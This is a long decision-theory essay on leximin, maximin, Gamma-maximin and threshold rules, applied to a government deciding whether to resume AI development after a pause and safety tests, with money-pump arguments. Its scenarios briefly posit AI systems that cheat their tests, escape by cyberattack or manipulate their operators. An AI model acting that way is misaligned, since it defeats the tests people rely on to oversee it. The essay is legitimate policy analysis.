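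Striking out states also corresponds exactly to Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities. After a pass, each of the three remaining states goes from a probability of one quarter to one third. The sum is then −1.048 for resuming and −1.4 for stopping. After a fail, it is −0.2 for stopping and −1 for resuming. A plan's sum at the outset is its sum after a pass plus its sum after a fail, so the test-led plan's sum is −1.048 − 0.2 = −1.248. The best plan therefore always consists of the best choice after each result, which gives a second proof that the plan holds.

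*Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty* (Fargier and Sabbadin, 2003) found a link of this kind for single decisions. It showed that refining worst-case rules so that they never select a dominated option produces a special kind of expected utility whose decision procedures generalise leximin. Ben Amor and colleagues extended the link to decision trees, where the utilities must be much steeper because they also have to preserve the order of the possibility degrees along each branch. In one of their examples, a scale with six grades becomes numbers from 1 down to 10^−91.

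Such numbers are better for proofs than for computing. In the experiments by Ben Amor and colleagues, the plan ranked best by the expected-utility version was also best by the exact lexicographic comparison less than 80 per cent of the time, because the computer lost the smallest differences. An analyst can avoid this by sorting the lists and comparing them directly, without transforming the utilities.

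Huntley and Troffaes find that Hammond's conditions largely match their own, apart from an independence axiom that applies only when some events in the tree have known probabilities. The tree for this pause has no such events, so Hammond's argument doesn't rule out leximin here.

Expected utility can lead to a later choice that disagrees with the original plan in one case that leximin avoids. Huntley and Troffaes give a tree in which a later choice follows an event with a probability of zero. Both plans are worth 1.2 at first, because the later choice doesn't affect the expected utility of either. But if the event happens, one option is worth 1.2 and the other only 1, so a planner who had settled on the worse option would want to switch. For the leximin user, every state on the list has the same positive probability, so every result that the list allows for has a positive probability too.

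Some readers will object to the equal probabilities. The government may have chosen leximin because it refused to say how probable hidden danger is, yet it acts as if hidden danger and the outside catastrophe were equally likely. Other probabilities can change the verdict. Suppose someone has the same utilities but puts hidden danger at 35 per cent, the outside catastrophe at 15 per cent and each of the other two states at 25 per cent. The test-led plan is then worth −0.408 and stopping after either result is worth −0.32, so stopping is better. The two plans tie when hidden danger is at 30 per cent and the outside catastrophe is at 20 per cent.

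A defender of leximin can answer that the equal probabilities come from one of Maskin's conditions, that the labels on the states make no difference. Someone with no reason to think one state likelier than another has no reason to reject that condition. This is a fair answer, but only for someone in that position. If the government's advisers all think hidden danger is much likelier than the outside catastrophe, their agreement has no effect on the leximin ranking. The probabilities also depend on the number of rows, so adding or splitting a row changes all of them.

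### Two other cautious rules

Maximin and Gamma-maximin are the likeliest alternatives for a government that wants to be cautious. Neither holds up as well at the review.

Maximin never reverses a strict preference between the outset and the review. Suppose two plans differ only in what they prescribe after a pass. A plan's worst score is the lower of its worst score after a pass and its worst score after a fail, and both plans have the same worst score after a fail. So if one plan has the higher worst score overall, it must also have the higher worst score after a pass, and maximin still prefers its choice at the review.

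The problem comes from ties, as in the earlier case where maximin let the government plan to extend after a clean result and then prefer to resume. Huntley and Troffaes use a case of this kind to show that maximin is not subtree perfect. In the four-state example, maximin would even let the government plan to resume after a fail, although resuming then means certain extinction and stopping scores 4. The government would surely change its mind before resuming, so nobody should have believed its published plan.

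Solving the tree backwards removes some of these plans. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* shows that backward induction finds a best plan for rules like maximin, because adding the same outcome to two options can turn a preference between them into a tie but can't reverse it. Maximin would then select stopping after a fail. After a pass, it would still rank resuming, with (0, 8, 9), equal to stopping, with (0, 4, 4), so the plan to stop after either result would remain.

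Ben Amor and colleagues call this the drowning effect, because one very bad outcome that two plans share hides every other difference between them. They tested how often it matters on random trees and found that at most 82 per cent of the plans that were best under the simple worst-case rule were also best under the lexicographic one. The share fell as the trees gained stages. The scores in these trees came from ten levels. In a table where every plan can end in extinction, all the plans tie under the worst-case rule, so the effect on a pause is probably larger.

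Gamma-maximin appeals to people who find leximin too extreme. The chooser starts with a set of probability distributions, calculates each option's expected value under every one of them, and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. This requires scores that show how much better one outcome is than another, not just how they rank. Gamma-maximin is less strict than maximin, which is equivalent to Gamma-maximin with every possible distribution in the set.

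The preference can also reverse outright. Huntley and Troffaes give a tree in which the lowest expected value at the start is 0.5 for one plan and −0.2 for the other. At the later decision point, it is −0.4 for the choice the first plan requires and 0 for the alternative. The chooser therefore strictly prefers the first plan at the start and strictly prefers to depart from it later, although nothing unforeseen has happened.

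A pause can produce exactly these numbers. Suppose that resuming is worth 2 if the AI system is safe and −1 if it is not, and that stopping is worth 0. The government consults two forecasts, and both give the system an even chance of passing its tests. Under the trusting forecast, a system that passes has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a system that fails has a 20 per cent chance. The suspicious forecast is based on the assumption that dangerous systems are good at cheating, so it reverses these two figures.

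| | Trusting forecast | Suspicious forecast | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the outset: resume after either result | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At the outset: resume only after a pass | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| At the outset: resume only after a fail | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| At the outset: stop after either result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After a pass: resume | 1.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| After a pass: stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
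| After a fail: resume | −0.4 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| After a fail: stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the tests, both forecasts put the chance that the system is safe at one half, so the plan to resume after either result looks good under both. Once a result arrives, the forecasts differ sharply, and one of them always makes resuming look bad. The government therefore plans to resume whatever the tests show, but prefers to stop once it sees either result. The plan was attractive because the risks of resuming after a pass and resuming after a fail offset each other, but when the government reviews the plan, it considers only the result it got. Economists can avoid this inconsistency by limiting Gamma-maximin to sets of probabilities with a "rectangular" structure, as *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) explains.

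A government that used leximin would not reverse itself here, because leximin ranks stopping highest both before and after the tests. There are four states, since the system may be safe or unsafe and may pass or fail. Resuming after either result gives (−1, −1, 2, 2), stopping after either result gives (0, 0, 0, 0), and the other two plans each include a −1. This consistency requires the government to reject from the start a plan with an expected value of 0.5 under both forecasts.

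## Finding what makes a later choice contradict the plan

The proof that a leximin plan holds assumes that the government keeps the same states, options and scores from the first decision to the review. If a government gets a result its plan provided for and then departs from the plan, still claiming to use leximin, either one of those three things has changed, or the government has made a mistake or switched to another rule. An observer with a dated copy of the original table can find out which. In the four-state example, resuming after a pass scores (0, 8, 9) in the original table and stopping for good scores (0, 4, 4), so leximin favours resuming. If officials do something else, the observer can compare their table with the original cell by cell.

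### A state divided in two

Suppose that during the pause an official splits the hidden danger row in two, one for escape by cyberattack and one for manipulation of the people who run the system. Both new rows copy the old one, with extinction if the government resumes and survival without AI if it stops. After a pass, resuming now gives (0, 0, 8, 9) and stopping gives (0, 4, 4, 4). Since 4 beats 0 at the second position, the government stops for good, even though nobody has learned anything about AI in the meantime.

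Leximin switches because it implicitly gives every row equal probability. Among the rows that remain after a pass, hidden danger used to be one of three and is now two of four, so its share rises from a third to a half. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) mentions Ahn and Ergin's account of choosers whose probabilities depend on how they divide the possibilities, in which dividing the states differently leaves likelihood ratios unchanged. Leximin's implicit probabilities fit that description, because any two rows always weigh the same. A disaster with two rows therefore weighs twice as much as a disaster with one.

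More generally, the verdict after a pass depends on how many rows hidden danger and the outside catastrophe each have. Resuming scores 0 in every hidden-danger row, and stopping scores 0 in every outside-catastrophe row. If hidden danger has more rows, stopping wins. Otherwise resuming wins, even in a tie, because its next-lowest scores are then higher. Someone who studies how AI systems deceive testers will think of many versions of hidden danger, and someone who studies pandemics will think of many versions of the outside catastrophe, so they could reach different verdicts from the same facts. Dividing fixable danger into more rows doesn't affect the choice.

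Maskin considered a condition that would forbid all this. He calls it deletion of repetitious states, and it requires that dividing a state into several not change the choice. He thinks it captures the idea of complete ignorance better than any other condition he lists. Maximin satisfies it, but leximin satisfies only a weaker version, which applies when no two options ever lead to equally good outcomes. The options' worst scores then differ, so the first comparison determines the choice and dividing a state makes no difference. Dividing a state can change leximin's choice only when options have tied scores, and their worst scores tie when every option can end in extinction.

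An observer can check for this kind of split by merging rows that match in every column and would produce the same test results, then ranking the options again. If the planned choice comes back, the split caused the contradiction. Officials may reply that the two dangers really are different, because some further test would catch manipulation and miss cyberattacks. That would justify separate rows, but the first decision would then need the longer list too. That list gives (0, 0, 4, 8, 9) for the test-led plan and (0, 4, 4, 4, 4) for stopping after either result, so the government should never have planned to resume. Either list produces a plan that holds if the government uses it throughout, and the contradiction arises only when the government switches from one to the other.

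### States nobody had listed

A government may also realise partway through that its list of states was incomplete. Suppose three months into the pause, before any tests, officials realise that a careless rival might finish a powerful system before the pause ends. The rival could be a foreign military laboratory or a company that has moved abroad. Officials could tell these apart using intelligence reports, so each gets its own row. If the government keeps pausing, the rival finishes first and the outcome is extinction. If it lifts the pause early, its own developers stay ahead and the outcome scores a poor but survivable 5. In the original four states, lifting early scores the same as building now, because the repairs are not finished.

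| State | Continue with the test-led plan | Lift early |
|---|---|---|
| Fixable danger | 9 | 0 |
| Outside catastrophe | 8 | 8 |
| Hidden danger | 0 | 0 |
| Visible danger | 4 | 0 |
| Rival is a military laboratory | 0 | 5 |
| Rival is a company abroad | 0 | 5 |
| Worst to best | (0, 0, 0, 4, 8, 9) | (0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 8) |

Both lists begin with three zeros, and then 5 is greater than 4, so the government lifts the pause. This result also depends on the number of rows for the rival. With a single row, continuing the pause would have (0, 0, 4, 8, 9) and lifting it early would have (0, 0, 0, 5, 8), so the pause would continue.

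Calling this government inconsistent would be harsh, because its plan could not cover a state that nobody had thought of. It needs a new plan, as it would after a test result that no branch of the tree covers. Economists who model unawareness treat such cases similarly. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) describes models that arrange lists of states by level of awareness, where a person at one level cannot conceive of some events that appear at a higher level. In one of these models, a person's preferences between options depend on their level of awareness and can change when they learn of something new that affects the outcomes.

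It is hard to tell a real discovery from a convenient one. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) represents a change in awareness as a move from one partition of the states to another, and notes that such a move can also represent framing effects and failures of recall. In the table, then, discovering a rival looks the same as hearing an old worry put more vividly, so the observer has to look for evidence elsewhere. A discovery usually has a date and a source, such as an inspector's report. If the minutes of the first meeting show that officials discussed a careless rival and left it out of the table, then adding it later means they have changed their minds about what to count, and lifting the pause is a reversal.

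By separability, adding a row for "something we haven't thought of" doesn't change the ranking if every option has the same score in it. Different scores could change the ranking, but anyone who could supply them would already know something about the unknown. The decision-maker in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* starts in roughly the same position as a planner who adds such a row. She is aware that there are objects but unaware of every particular object she will meet.

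### An option the plan left out

Suppose the AI has passed its tests and somebody proposes another three months of testing, which the original plan did not include. Under fixable danger, the extension scores 8 because the extra delay does a little harm. Under the outside catastrophe, the extension scores 3 because AI arrives late and averts only part of the disaster. Under hidden danger, it scores 4 because the further tests expose the fault and the government stops. The extension is the only option that cannot end in extinction, and leximin ranks its scores of (3, 4, 8) above the (0, 8, 9) for resuming because its worst score is higher.

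If the analyst puts the extension into the original tree, the plan to extend after a pass and stop after a fail has scores of (3, 4, 4, 8). Leximin ranks this above the test-led plan's (0, 4, 8, 9), so the government would have planned to extend. Separability guarantees this whenever the states and scores stay the same. The mistake was therefore leaving the extension off the original list of options. The observer should ask whether the option was available when the government made its plan. More testing is nearly always available, but an inspection method invented during the pause was not. Whether leximin would favor another extension three months later depends on how the scores change as the pause grows longer.

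If the set of states stays fixed, a new option can make a later choice contradict the plan only if the new option is itself chosen. Leximin compares two options by their own outcomes, so adding a third cannot change their order. If officials cite the chance of further testing as their reason for departing from the plan and then stop for good, the further testing does not explain their choice.

One awkward exception combines a new option with a divided state. Suppose someone proposes resuming with the system disconnected from all networks. This would prevent an escape by cyberattack but not by manipulation, so the option has no single score under hidden danger and the analyst has to divide that row. Say it scores 6 under fixable danger and the cyberattack version of hidden danger, and 0 in the other two states, because a disconnected system can't avert the outside catastrophe. Its list is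 (0, 0, 6, 6), which ranks below both resuming and stopping, so nobody would choose it. But dividing the row changes the lists to (0, 0, 8, 9) for resuming and (0, 4, 4, 4) for stopping, so the government now stops for good because of an option it rejected. An observer can detect this by deleting the options that no one chose, merging any rows that then match, and ranking again.

This also means that a rule about merging states can't stop whoever proposes options from lengthening the list. A government could prevent needless splitting by promising to use the shortest list of states that its options and tests allow, but the length of that list depends on which options are being considered.

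### Outcomes scored afresh

After six months without new AI models, officials might decide that life without them is much better than they had thought. Suppose they raise the score for surviving without advanced AI from 4 to 8.5. After a pass, the scores for stopping become (0, 8.5, 8.5), while those for resuming remain (0, 8, 9). The lowest scores are equal, so leximin favors stopping because its second-lowest score is higher.

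Raising the 4 to 7.9 would not change the verdict, and at exactly 8 resuming would still win on the third position. The verdict changes only when the score passes 8, the score for a world where advanced AI arrives and averts the outside catastrophe. The observer can therefore ask officials, without using numbers, whether they now think never having advanced AI is better than having it arrive and avert a disaster. If they say no, their new score is a mistake. A much smaller change is enough at the bottom of the scale, where officials need only decide that extinction from the outside catastrophe is slightly less bad than extinction caused by AI.

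A second check is possible because one outcome can fill several cells. Stopping leads to survival without advanced AI whether the danger is fixable, hidden or visible. Officials who have changed their view of that outcome must change all three cells. If they raise only the scores that help the choice they now favour, they have given the same outcome two scores.

The reason for the change matters too. If the pause did less economic damage than officials feared, they have learned a fact about the world. The original table could have included states in which a pause does little damage and states in which it does a lot, and the plan could have said what to do in each. If officials have grown used to the pause, or an election has replaced them, the people deciding now want different things, and no branch of the plan that depended on evidence could have covered that. Ulysses expected this kind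 of change, so he had his crew tie him to the mast.

### Listing each outcome once

Dividing a state is the most worrying of these changes because it can happen without any discovery or change of mind. The obvious remedy is distinct-outcome leximin, which lists each different outcome once, however many states lead to it. Extinction still appears once even if hidden danger has ten rows. After a pass, the distinct outcomes are {0, 8, 9} for resuming and {0, 4} for stopping, so resuming wins however anyone divides the states.

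*An axiomatic characterization of the lexicographic maximin extension of an ordering* (Pattanaik and Peleg, 1984) sets out conditions that single out this rule. When one list runs out before any difference appears, the rule ranks the longer one higher. The paper gives good reasons for working with outcomes alone. A farmer who divides a season's possible rainfall, anywhere from 5 to 40 inches, into adequate, excessive and inadequate must do so somewhat arbitrarily. A committee that draws up a shortlist for a large electorate may be unable to list every way the electorate could vote. A government trying to list everything that might go wrong with AI faces both problems.

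However, the rule reverses itself in a new example, where a failed test means a dangerous system has already escaped, so nothing the government does afterwards can help.

| Choice after a pass | Pass, system safe | Pass, system dangerous | Fail | Distinct outcomes at the outset | Distinct outcomes after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume | 9 | 0 | 0 | {0, 9} | {0, 9} |
| Extend | 5 | 2 | 0 | {0, 2, 5} | {2, 5} |

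At the outset the two plans tie at 0, and then 9 beats 2, so the government plans to resume. After a pass, 2 beats 0, so it prefers to extend, even though the states, options and scores are the same throughout. Ordinary leximin chooses to extend both times, comparing (0, 0, 9) with (0, 2, 5) at the outset and (0, 9) with (2, 5) after a pass.

In the variant, the later choice contradicts the plan because the 0 after a fail hides the 0 that resuming risks after a pass. At the outset, extinction is already on the list of possible outcomes, so the danger in resuming adds nothing to it. At the review after a pass, a fail has been ruled out and the danger counts. The government could foresee this, because the two choices are equally bad after a fail and extending is better after a pass. No test result would make it prefer to resume, yet at the outset it ranks the plan to resume first. *Making Decisions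 Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) defines dynamic consistency in a way that forbids this, since a decision rule that someone prefers after the evidence must also be the one they prefer beforehand. The paper also has an example in which a person who guards against the worst expected result knows, before observing anything, that their view of the best rule will change.

Pattanaik and Peleg's conditions allow the reversal. The condition closest to separability, strong Fishburn monotonicity, requires that adding the same outcome to two sets not change how they rank, but only when the sets have nothing in common and neither already contains the added outcome. Here the added outcome is 0, which is already in the set for resuming. If a fail scored 1 instead, the lists at the outset would be {0, 1, 9} for resuming and {1, 2, 5} for extending, and extending would win both then and at the later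 choice.

The variant does even worse in the four-state example. The test-led plan has {0, 4, 8, 9} and building now has {0, 8}, so building now wins at the second position, 8 to 4, even though the test-led plan does at least as well in every state and better in two. The 4 comes from stopping under visible danger, where building now ends in extinction. It counts against the test-led plan because it adds a low score near the front of the list, whereas another extinction would leave the list unchanged. Pattanaik and Peleg concede that outcome sets lose this kind of information. In their example, one action yields (0, 0, 2) and another yields (2, 0, 2). The second is never worse and sometimes better, but both reduce to {0, 2}. Of the five plans, the variant ranks resuming after either result highest, with {0, 8, 9}. A government that adopted this plan would abandon it on seeing a fail, when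 resuming scores 0 and stopping scores 4.

Working backwards through the tree doesn't fix the rule. *Deciding under Ignorance* questions whether anyone should value a whole strategy by pooling all the outcomes it can reach, and suggests that solving the tree from its last decisions may give more intuitive answers. On the four-state tree, distinct-outcome leximin would then resume after a pass and stop after a fail, as one would hope. But the government still has to compare pausing, with outcomes {0, 4, 8, 9}, against building now, with {0, 8}. The rule chooses to build now, so the government avoids a reversal by never pausing.

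The variant also depends on how people describe outcomes, because Pattanaik and Peleg's definition lists equally bad outcomes separately. If an analyst treats extinction by cyberattack and extinction by manipulation as different outcomes, the outcomes of resuming after a pass are worth (0, 0, 8, 9) and those of stopping are worth (0, 4), so the government stops for good. People can therefore disagree about how to divide outcomes, just as they can about how to divide states.

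### What a rule gives up to avoid both problems

Leximin counts states, so its verdicts can depend on how people divide them. Its variant ignores the count but produces reversals. Some rules avoid both problems, but they use only the worst and best outcomes. A short argument from two conditions shows why it is hard for a rule to use more than these without states. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) discusses both conditions. Simple dominance requires that getting the better of two outcomes for certain beats a set containing both, and that this set beats getting the worse one for certain. Independence requires that adding the same new outcome to two sets never reverses a strict preference between them.

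By dominance, {0, 4} beats {0}. By independence, adding 9 to both makes {0, 4, 9} at least as good as {0, 9}. Also by dominance, {9} beats {4, 9}, and adding 0 to both makes {0, 9} at least as good as {0, 4, 9}. The two sets must therefore be equally good, so the 4 in the middle makes no difference. Barbera, Barrett and Pattanaik, in *On Some Axioms for Ranking Sets of Alternatives*, likewise found that two fairly mild conditions make every set equivalent to the set of its least and greatest elements.

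Slightly stronger requirements lead to a contradiction. The Gärdenfors principle says that adding an outcome better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Endriss, 2011) presents a theorem by Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg that no complete ranking of sets can satisfy both this principle and independence once there are enough outcomes. *Axiomatic Characterization of Indirect Utility and Lexicographic Extensions* (Lahiri, 1999) gives the number as six.

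The proof compares {4} with {2, 5} on a scale from 1 to 6. If {4} is better, then adding 1 to both makes {1, 4} at least as good as {1, 2, 5}, which is equivalent to {1, 5} because only a set's lowest and highest members matter. But {1, 5} is also equivalent to {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which is better than {1, 2, 3, 4}, which is equivalent to {1, 4}. So {1, 5} must be better than {1, 4}, which is a contradiction. If instead {2, 5} is at least as good as {4}, then it is better than {3}, and adding 6 to both makes {2, 6} at least as good as {3, 6}. The same reasoning, applied to the lowest members instead of the highest, shows that {2, 6} must be worse, which is again a contradiction. As Maly (2022) makes clear in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, the theorem assumes a ranking of every non-empty set. A rule that ranks only a few particular plans might therefore avoid the contradiction, but a rule for pauses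 in general could hardly rely on that.

Giang (2012), in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, asked which decision rules for complete ignorance stay consistent when evidence arrives. He represents complete ignorance by treating every event that is neither certain nor impossible as equally plausible, however many states it contains. A completely ignorant person who learns that some states are false remains just as ignorant about the rest. No single probability function behaves like this, so by Giang's standard a leximin user, who in effect gives every row the same probability, is not completely ignorant.

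Giang checks whether a decision rule is sequentially consistent. Valuing what would follow each test result, and then valuing the list of those values, must give the same answer as valuing the whole plan at once. The Hurwicz rule, which takes a weighted average of the worst and best outcomes, fails. With equal weights, a plan that could end in 0 or 8 is worth 4. Suppose a test will either show that the outcome is 0 or leave both outcomes open. The plan will be worth 0 after the first result and 4 after the second. These average to 2, so the plan loses half its value merely because some information arrives early.

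Giang then assumes that a sure outcome is worth itself, that only the worst and best outcomes matter, that improving either never lowers a plan's value, and that small changes in outcomes never make the value jump. He proves that every sequentially consistent rule then has the same form. The chooser fixes a score a, and a plan's value is the middle score among its worst outcome, its best outcome and a. If a is the bottom of the scale, the rule is maximin, and if a is the top, a plan is worth its best outcome. The rule uses only the order of the scores, so it suits the scores used here. It avoids Kannai and Peleg's contradiction by violating the Gärdenfors principle. With a set at 5, {0, 8} and {0, 8, 9} are both worth 5, although the second adds a better outcome.

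Fargier and Guillaume found two more rules by allowing jumps. Both use a threshold e that separates hazards from opportunities. The cautious rule values a plan at its worst outcome if that falls below e, and otherwise at its best. The adventurous rule values a plan at its best outcome if that reaches e, and otherwise at its worst. They prove that both rules are compatible with dynamic consistency, with tree reduction and with looking only at what can still happen. Splitting a state into several doesn't change a plan's value under either rule, because its worst and best outcomes stay the same. Here are all three rules applied to the four-state example, with a and e both set to 5.

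| Plan | Worst and best | Giang's rule | Cautious threshold rule | Adventurous threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume after a pass, stop after a fail | 0, 9 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Stop after either result | 0, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Resume after either result | 0, 9 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Stop after a pass, resume after a fail | 0, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Build now | 0, 8 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

Giang's rule ranks neither the test-led plan nor building now above the other. The cautious rule ties all five plans. The adventurous rule favours a pause, but only because its best outcome is 9 instead of 8, which is an odd reason for a cautious government. Fargier and Guillaume consider this rule too adventurous, since a single possible opportunity can settle the decision even if every other outcome is hazardous. Whatever the values of a and e, all three rules tie the test-led plan with the plan to resume after either result,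 because those plans have the same worst and best outcomes. Like maximin, the three rules never reverse a strict preference, but they allow a government to publish a plan to resume after a failed test and then decide not to resume when the test fails.

The cautious rule is more useful when some plan can avoid extinction. With the three-month extension on the list, the plan to extend after a pass and stop after a fail has a worst score of 3, and the rule prefers it to all the others for any e above 0. The rule is also appealing for staged decisions because it can be conservative while a hazard remains and turn to the best available opportunity once the evidence has ruled out every outcome below e. Its drawback is that a plan's value can jump at the threshold. With e at 5, raising a plan's worst outcome from 4 to 5 can raise its value from 4 to 9. A later version of the work, *Sequential decision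 making under ordinal uncertainty*, extends the approach to events that people can grade as more or less possible, which would let a government use some of what its advisers believe.

An older theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, which Maskin restates, suggests that a more sophisticated rule won't do much better. The theorem covers rules that put options in a single order, ignore the labels on states, never reject an option for one that does no better in any state, and ignore repeated states. Any such rule can depend only on each option's worst and best outcomes. In the four-state example, every plan's worst outcome is extinction, so a government that ignores repeated states has no cautious reason to prefer the pause. If it counts them, it must defend its list of states as well as its scores, and show at the review that the list has not changed.

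## Testing whether the rule can be exploited across stages

A government that lets its list of states change can become inconsistent, and anyone who can predict the change can exploit the government. The usual test for such exploitation is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that leaves it worse off in some states and better off in none. Alex's three computer trades were a money pump, because he ended up with the computer he started with and three dollars less.

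*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) adds that, for the test to be fair, the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, since an agent who loses to a better-informed trader need not be irrational. But the trader need not mean any harm. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty imagines a kindly ice-cream seller who only wants people to have the flavour they like, and his customer still ends up poorer with the same ice cream.

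### Why a fixed list is safe

No one can money-pump a leximin user whose list of states stays fixed, because leximin then ranks plans as one particular expected-utility maximiser would. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) lists immunity to money pumps as one of the attractions of maximising expected utility.

Each trade the government accepts takes it to a plan that ranks at least as high as the one it gave up, so its last plan ranks at least as high as its first. The last plan therefore can't be worse than the first in some states and better in none, because such a plan would rank below the first. This holds even when test results arrive between trades because, by separability, a trade that improves the government's position after a pass also improves its whole plan as ranked at the outset.

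### A pump that works by redescription

Suppose the list changes after the AI has passed its tests, when the government is about to resume. Somebody persuades officials to split hidden danger into two rows, escape by cyberattack and manipulation of the operators. A trader then offers to let the government switch from resuming to stopping for good, in exchange for a debt due next year. Nobody will collect the debt if humanity is extinct, so it lowers every outcome except extinction by 0.1, where 0.1 means only "slightly worse". Before the government acts on its choice, officials merge the two rows again, and the trader offers the reverse swap at the same price.

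| Offer | Fixable danger | Outside catastrophe | Hidden danger | Worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, split list: keep resuming | 9 | 8 | 0, 0 | (0, 0, 8, 9) |
| First, split list: pay and stop | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9, 3.9 | (0, 3.9, 3.9, 3.9) |
| Second, merged list: keep stopping | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 | (0, 3.9, 3.9) |
| Second, merged list: pay and resume | 8.8 | 7.8 | 0 | (0, 7.8, 8.8) |

The government accepts both offers because each raises the second-worst value, from 0 to 3.9 in the first offer and from 3.9 to 7.8 in the second. It began with (9, 8, 0) and ends with (8.8, 7.8, 0), which is worse in two states and better in none, and it has learned nothing new about AI.

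The trader can repeat this until the payments make surviving without AI no better than extinction, at which point the first swap is no longer attractive. The same limit applies to a single payment, so the trader could take almost everything that makes survival worth having in the first swap alone.

The pump fails if the payment lowers the worst outcome, even slightly. Suppose the government had to pay at once, and the payment made the last months before an extinction slightly worse. Paying and stopping would then give (−0.1, 3.9, 3.9, 3.9), which loses to (0, 0, 8, 9) because its worst outcome is lower. The trader therefore has to collect only from survivors.

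The return swap looks like a weak point too, since it requires officials to disregard a distinction they have just drawn. In *Framing Contingencies*, Ahn and Ergin (2007) study people whose judgments depend on how the possibilities are listed. In their example, one health plan lists surgery with a $500 deductible, and another lists laminotomies (spinal operations) and other surgeries separately, each with the same deductible. The cover is effectively identical, but a customer might pay more for the second plan because naming a particular operation makes surgery seem more likely. The trader's first swap exploits a similar effect. Ahn and Ergin also observe that a seller can't make a customer forget an event after mentioning it, so a series of offers can only lengthen her list of possibilities.

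That doesn't protect the government, because the trader can get it to resume by splitting a different danger. If officials divide the outside catastrophe into a natural pandemic and an engineered one, the list has two rows for each danger. Paying to resume gives (0, 0, 7.8, 7.8, 8.8) and staying with the stop gives (0, 0, 3.9, 3.9, 3.9), so the government pays to resume. A third version of hidden danger would make it stop again, and a third version of the outside catastrophe would make it resume again, without anyone having to forget the earlier splits.

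### A government that sees it coming

The two-swap version fails if officials know that both offers are coming and how the list will change. They can then see that accepting the first swap leads to resuming with 0.2 less, so they refuse it and resume without that loss.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a pump that gets round this defence by asking for the money first. It works on someone who holds A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The trader offers to let them keep A for a small fee. If they refuse, they can swap A for B, and if they refuse that too, they can swap A for C. They know they would accept the last offer, because they prefer C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between paying to keep A and ending up with B, so they pay,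 although they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

The same design works against leximin with one change to the list. Suppose officials are still using the merged list, on which resuming wins, but know that a briefing next week will split hidden danger and that they will then stop for good. A developer offers to make the restart irrevocable today, again for a payment that only survivors would owe. On the merged list, paying gives (0, 7.9, 8.9), while waiting leads to stopping, which gives (0, 4, 4). The officials therefore pay for a restart that they could have had for free by hearing the briefing and resuming anyway. Jaffray treats paying to avoid information as a failure in itself, because a chooser is free to ignore what they learn.

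This version exploits officials only if they expect to be swayed later by a list they don't accept now. Officials who know what the briefing will say already know about the two kinds of hidden danger, so they could use the longer list today. On that list, stopping wins from the start and the developer's offer doesn't tempt them. It would be odd for one person to expect to be swayed by a list they now reject, but it is easy to imagine in a ministry that expects a new committee to take over the review.

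### Who writes the list

Developers who want to restart would benefit if the table listed many disasters that only AI can avert and had a single row for hidden danger. Campaigners for a longer pause would benefit from the opposite. Regulators have the most influence, because they draw up the table and decide which differences between states the tests should look for. They could also skew the table unintentionally, by asking specialists in AI deception to write the hidden-danger rows and assigning no one to write the others.

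Splitting probably works best on people who know little about the subject, and nobody has experience of the states in a table about advanced AI. Ahn and Ergin describe an experiment in which MBA students at Duke University estimated the chances that recent graduates' salaries fell into various ranges. Their estimates for Harvard law graduates changed a great deal with how finely the experimenters divided the ranges, but their estimates for graduates of their own programme changed much less.

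Each of these groups wants the government to move in one direction and stay there, so none would want to run the pump. The likelier danger is that they succeed in turn. If the government recalls its inspectors and lets companies restart their data centres, then reverses both decisions after the next hearing, the cost of switching acts like the trader's fee, even though there is no trader. Whether leximin allows this depends on a detail that ought not to matter much. The government may keep switching if the cost would fall only on survivors, but it won't switch at all if some of the cost would also be felt before an extinction.

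### Ties and slivers

Two further weaknesses appear even when the list stays fixed. The first affects maximin. Suppose someone asks the government to give up 0.1 in every surviving state and offers nothing in return. The test-led plan would go from (9, 8, 0, 4) to (8.9, 7.9, 0, 3.9). Its worst outcome is still extinction, so maximin ranks the two plans equally and permits the government to accept. Jaffray would call the second plan dominated, because another available plan does at least as well whatever happens and sometimes better. Gustafsson remarks that there is nothing irrational about freely losing money if you don't prefer having more of it. A maximin user could use that defence only by claiming not to care how well the survivors live.

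Leximin never accepts a loss that brings no gain, but it rejects some offers that would bring large gains for a tiny loss. Suppose an offer raises the outcome to 10, the best possible score, in three of the four states, including visible danger, but brings extinction forward by a day in hidden danger. If officials score the earlier extinction as −0.1, the offer gives (−0.1, 10, 10, 10). Leximin ranks this below the test-led plan's (0, 4, 8, 9) because the offer's worst outcome is lower.

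Gustafsson discusses preferences of this kind in connection with continuity, an axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires that some gamble between A and C, with a high enough chance of A, be better than getting B for certain, and that another, with a high enough chance of C, be worse. His example of a violation is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but who won't accept any chance of death, however small, for a chance at the second bar.

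In what he calls the Lexi-Pessimist Pump, the person holds a gamble that almost certainly gives A and otherwise gives C. Because they rank every such gamble below B, they will pay a fixed amount to swap it for A for certain, and the amount doesn't shrink as the chance of C approaches zero. A trader can therefore collect the fee with only a tiny risk of having to provide anything.

A leximin user behaves in the same way if the list is long enough. They would swap a plan that scores 9 in all but one of a million states, and ends in extinction in the other, for a plan that scores 1 in every state. They would do the same with a billion states.

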